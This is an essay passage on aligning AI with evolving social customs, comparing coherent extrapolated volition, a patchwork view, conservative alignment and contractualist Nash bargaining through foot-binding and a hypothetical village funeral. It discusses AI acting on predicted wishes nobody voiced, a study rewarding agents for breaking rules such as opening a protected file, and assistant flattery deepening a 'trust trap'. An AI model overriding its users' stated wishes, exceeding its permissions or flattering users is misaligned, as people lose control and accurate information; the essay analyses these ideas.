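One way to separate the custom from the value is to ask what people would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed this as a goal for AI. According to a reference page of the same name on the online forum LessWrong, the AI would predict what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up farther together. It would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge.

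This proposal works well for foot-binding. Parents who knew that binding harmed their daughters, and that girls elsewhere married without it, would probably have wanted everyone to stop, and the AI could have acted on that without waiting for them to say so.

Critics, including several of the researchers behind the pattern-completion theory of norms, doubt that people's wishes would converge in harder cases. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues point out that many disagreements have survived more education, information and time to think. Some people think fairness means equal shares, while others think it means giving according to need, effort or rank. Leibo and colleagues also object to treating an imagined agreement as more authoritative than what people actually say, because this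 makes it easy to dismiss anyone who doesn't fit the prediction.

Defenders reply that the proposal doesn't depend on convergence, though Yudkowsky may have predicted that many disagreements would disappear. If people's extrapolated wishes agree only in part, the AI should act on that part, and if they don't agree at all, it should report that the procedure has failed. This makes the proposal safer but less useful for disputed customs, because the AI can offer less guidance the more deeply people disagree.

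The AI's predictions would also be hard to check, because nobody can observe what a village would want if its members had grown up farther together. People could test parts of a prediction, for example by giving villagers the missing information and seeing whether they change their minds. That information might include where the villagers' own values came from, and the dispute over evolutionary debunking shows that people disagree about what such knowledge should change.

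### Living with lasting disagreement

Leibo and colleagues prefer to assume that disagreement is permanent. They borrow from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together a large quilt of many colours. Each patch is a community with its own norms, and the stitches are the courts, conventions and habits of compromise that let communities live side by side. They want AI developers to ask how we can live together, rather than how to align AI with "human values", as if there were one set.

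An AI designed this way would try to act appropriately in each community. It might speak bluntly where people see bluntness as honest, and indirectly where they find bluntness rude. It wouldn't need to decide which community was right. It would also have to deal with norms that affect outsiders, such as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding or an environmental group campaigns for rules that bind everyone.

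Peaceful coexistence can be a low standard, though. Families who bound their daughters' feet lived together peacefully for centuries, and the girls had too little power to disrupt that peace. Leibo and colleagues say that people may uphold an arrangement because they think it legitimate, because someone forces them to, because it benefits the powerful, or out of inertia. These plausibly explain why a society holds together, but most of them would give a girl with broken toes no reason to accept footbinding.

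Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes". They think communities can defend shared procedures and condemn extreme acts such as war crimes, while recognising that people invented these standards. They could add that the pledge societies were an excellent example of what they call sewing, because they gave families a new way to marry without first settling what was true about women's honour. That seems a fair description of how reform worked. But the reformers also thought foot-binding was wrong, and an AI would need some moral view of that kind to know whether to help them or the parents who wanted to continue the practice.

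### Protecting institutions and the arguments within them

Some alignment researchers who describe themselves as conservative also think lasting disagreement is normal, but they go further and value some of it. They define a conservative as someone who treats existing rules as legitimate until somebody shows that they do harm, and a liberal as someone who treats rules as suspect until somebody justifies them. They argue that most people who propose ways to align AI take the liberal side without noticing. In their view, an AI that keeps removing whatever frustrates people will eventually remove the limits and obligations that give people's lives meaning.

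They compare this to a child who asks why she can't stay up late on this one Saturday. Her parents can't think of a strong reason, but if they agree, they set a precedent for next Saturday. Each exception may be harmless, but enough of them leave the family with no bedtime. Like Chesterton with his fence, these researchers would put the burden of proof on whoever wants the change, but they are more concerned with how rules support one another than with the hidden purpose of any single rule.

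They conclude that aligning AI is at heart a conservative project. They want AI to help communities maintain their institutions and conduct their disputes, without settling the disputes for them. One reader objected that this would count against democracy, markets and mediation, which also exist to resolve conflict. They answered that they don't think conflict is good in itself, but they worry about solutions that bypass the people involved, so that nobody has to persuade anyone or give anything up.

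Another critic thinks the whole plan is hopeless because economic competition will eliminate old norms. Communities that refuse to adapt to advanced AI will lose resources to those that do, whatever anyone thinks of tradition. The critic allows a few exceptions, such as a very slow, carefully regulated transition or a single power that enforces the old rules everywhere, but doubts that conservatives would welcome the second. The researchers accept that the present course would preserve nobody's values. They say they are trying to work out what future to aim for and don't yet have a plan for reaching it.

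The history of foot-binding gives the critic only partial support. If Gates is right, factories helped end the custom. Yet a missionary reported in 1865 that every Chinese family would bind if not for poverty, and in Sudan infibulation spread further as the country developed. Growing richer can let people afford a custom they couldn't afford before. Advanced AI might still be different, because a community that could get everything it needed from machines would have less reason to compromise with its neighbours.

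Foot-binding did visible harm, so a conservative who asked for evidence would have found it. But placing the burden of proof on those who want to drop a custom could protect a harmful one for a very long time if its victims can't speak freely or the harm takes decades to appear.

### What those affected could agree to

*Contractualism* is the view that people with different values can decide what to do by asking what they would all agree to under fair conditions. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose it as a standard for AI. They mean agreements that people enter freely because each of them does better than under the best alternative.

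To make this precise, they suggest the *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash. If Δ*u*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is how much person *i* gains from arrangement *x*, compared with having no agreement, the best arrangement is the one with the largest product:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x)$$

Multiplying the gains penalizes arrangements that leave one person with almost nothing. Gains of 9 and 1 have a product of 9, while gains of 5 and 5 have a product of 25.

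Bringing everyone together to negotiate each decision would take far too long, so the AI chooses between cheaper methods. It can follow a rule, which Levine and colleagues treat as the stored result of an earlier agreement. It can simulate the negotiation by modelling what each person wants, or ask the people themselves. It picks the method *m* with the best expected result after subtracting the cost *C* of using it:

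$$\max_{m}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m,x_m)\right]$$

Suppose a town forbids noise after 10 p.m., but everyone within earshot of a New Year's Eve party has been invited and has agreed to it. An AI would object to the party if it knew only the rule, but not if it treated the rule as a substitute for negotiating with the neighbours, who in this case have already reached a better agreement themselves.

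Levine and colleagues tested part of this idea on four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In the 120 hard cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did poorly on these cases. Models told to simulate a bargain were almost always right but used the most computation. Models told to choose a method first used an amount in between and were still usually right.

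The researchers wrote the cases themselves and counted an answer as correct if it matched the contractualist ideal, so it is unsurprising that models did best when told to look for mutual benefit. The experiment shows that a prompt can make models spend effort where it helps, but not that people in such situations would accept the results.

A custom may also not reflect any agreement. Foot-binding spread because families imitated their social superiors, and nobody negotiated it. An AI that treated every old rule as a bargain would wrongly assume that people had consented to foot-binding. Contractualists can answer that their test is what people would agree to now. Foot-binding fails that test, since families gave it up when they could agree to do so together through the pledge. The AI would also have to consider the six-year-old girls, who had the most to lose but couldn't bargain for themselves.

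### Freezing customs or driving them

All four approaches have to deal with the fact that people's values change, sometimes because of the AI. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of people who each have a personal AI assistant. The assistant keeps a record of its user's values and, through constant conversation, draws her towards that record. For one person, the model is

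$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

*V* is what the person values, *M* is the assistant's record, and *E* is the set of values that would serve her best in present conditions. The dots stand for rates of change. *α* is how strongly the assistant influences her, *w* is how quickly she learns from the world, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its record.

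If conditions change at a steady rate, her values settle at a fixed delay behind them:

$$\text{delay} = \frac{1 + \alpha/\lambda}{w}$$

With the researchers' usual setting of *w* = 0.05, someone without an assistant is 20 steps behind. With an assistant, she is 40 steps behind if *α* and *λ* are both 0.1, and 100 steps behind if *α* rises to 0.4. The delay is shorter if the assistant updates faster. With *α* at 0.1 and *λ* at 0.4, she is 25 steps behind.

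She may never notice, because in the model people use their assistants more or less depending on how closely the assistants' records match their values, and the two can still match closely when both have failed to keep up with changes in the world. The researchers call this a *trust trap*. Flattery makes it worse by hiding differences between the assistant and its user that might have made her question it.

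Institutions can fall behind too. In an extension of the model, conditions depend partly on what people already value, as when a legislature follows public opinion. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn, conditions change at half the speed they otherwise would. Adding assistants with *α* equal to *λ* reduces that fraction from half to a third.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should reduce its influence and update its record faster when its user's values no longer suit her circumstances. In their equations, the assistant can do this because it can measure the distance between *V* and *E*. A real assistant would have to estimate *E*, so it would already need a good idea of what its user ought to value. The researchers acknowledge that it would need a substitute for this measurement.

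They also assume that moving towards *E* is an improvement. In Song dynasty China, the values that benefited a family were shifting towards foot-binding. By the model's measure, an assistant that kept parents attached to older values would have failed them. Tomašev and colleagues accept this limitation and note that holding on to older values could protect people from some harmful changes, such as the erosion of human rights.

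The opposite danger is that an AI follows every change and so helps cause it. The researchers mention only that very fast updating could make behaviour swing back and forth. Their basic model can't show an assistant starting a trend, because each assistant pulls its user only towards her own past. A real company's assistant serves millions of people and learns from all of them. If it detected that a few families had dropped a custom and began recommending that everybody do the same, its next round of data would show the custom declining, and it would more confidently recommend dropping it.

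Mackie's account suggests that when a custom depends on what people expect of one another, a modest push can take it past a tipping point. An AI assistant that advised half the families in a marriage market could have ended foot-binding within a few years. It could end a custom that most people loved just as quickly, if enough of them came to think the others were giving it up.

### A seven-day funeral

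In a hypothetical village, a bereaved family must feed everyone for seven days, which costs half a year's income. Older people want to keep the rite as it is, while most people under forty want to shorten it to two days. Many families plan funerals with the same AI system. A man whose mother has just died asks it to plan a two-day rite.

The system should first find out whether this is another case like foot-binding. The elders may also want a shorter rite, and each may insist on seven days only because a family that stopped early would look mean. The system could ask them privately what they would choose if everyone changed together. If nearly all of them said two days, defenders of any of the four approaches could support a public agreement to change, though conservatives would want the villagers to make the agreement themselves.

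Suppose the elders really do want seven days. A system following coherent extrapolated volition would try to predict what both generations would want if they understood each other better. Some of the young have never buried a parent. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosopher L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences change what people value in ways they can't foresee, and a parent's death may well be one. Some of the elders may not know how many families are still paying for the last funeral. If the system predicted that everyone would come to prefer four days, it would have reason to work towards four days, though nobody in the village had asked for that. If it predicted that they would still disagree about the length, it could still act on a shared wish that no family should be ruined, perhaps by finding cheaper food.

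A system built on the patchwork view would be more willing to plan the two days the man asked for. It would warn him who was likely to take offence and help him explain himself. It might also suggest that the village agree on a minimum, such as stopping work on the day of the burial, and leave the rest to each household. But this compromise would disadvantage people who want the longer rite. An old woman who has fed her neighbours at funerals for forty years expects them to come for seven days when her husband dies. If a third of the village goes home after two, she no longer has the rite she wanted, even though nobody has forbidden it.

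On the conservative view, this is why the man shouldn't settle the matter alone with a machine. Funerals should last seven days until the village changes the custom through its own institutions, and one exception would make the next easier to ask for. The system might help him raise the money or put his case to the elders. If the young won that argument, the system would plan two-day funerals from then on. In the meantime, the man has a burial to arrange this week, and he would bear most of the burden of a dispute that might last for years.

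A contractualist system would look for terms that both sides could accept. Suppose that without an agreement, the village would split and each household would mourn alone. The table gives invented gains for each side compared with that outcome.

| Length of the rite | Elders' gain | Young people's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Four days | 4 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
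| Two days | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

The total gain is highest for two days, but the Nash product is highest for four, because two days would leave the elders with very little. The result depends on what happens if the two groups fail to agree. If the young could easily move to a city and hold their own funerals there, having no agreement would be better for them by, say, 2, and their gains from seven, four and two days would fall to −1, 1 and 6. They would then reject seven days, and the product would be 4 for four days and 6 for two. The system would now recommend two days, which is worse for the elders, only because the young could leave more easily.

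Levine and colleagues allow for other standards, such as choosing terms that nobody could reasonably reject, which might give less weight to each party's ability to walk away. Any version would still have to include or exclude the man's mother as a party to the agreement. She fed her neighbours for decades on the understanding that they would do the same for her.

Whichever approach its developers choose, the system's advice to this man will affect other villagers. If it plans most of the village's funerals and offers four days as the default, families may treat four days as the new custom before anyone has agreed to it. The Chinese pledge societies told people openly what they wanted to change and asked each family to join. The villagers would need the system to be at least as open with them, including about what it was recommending to their neighbours, to decide for themselves how long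 to mourn.
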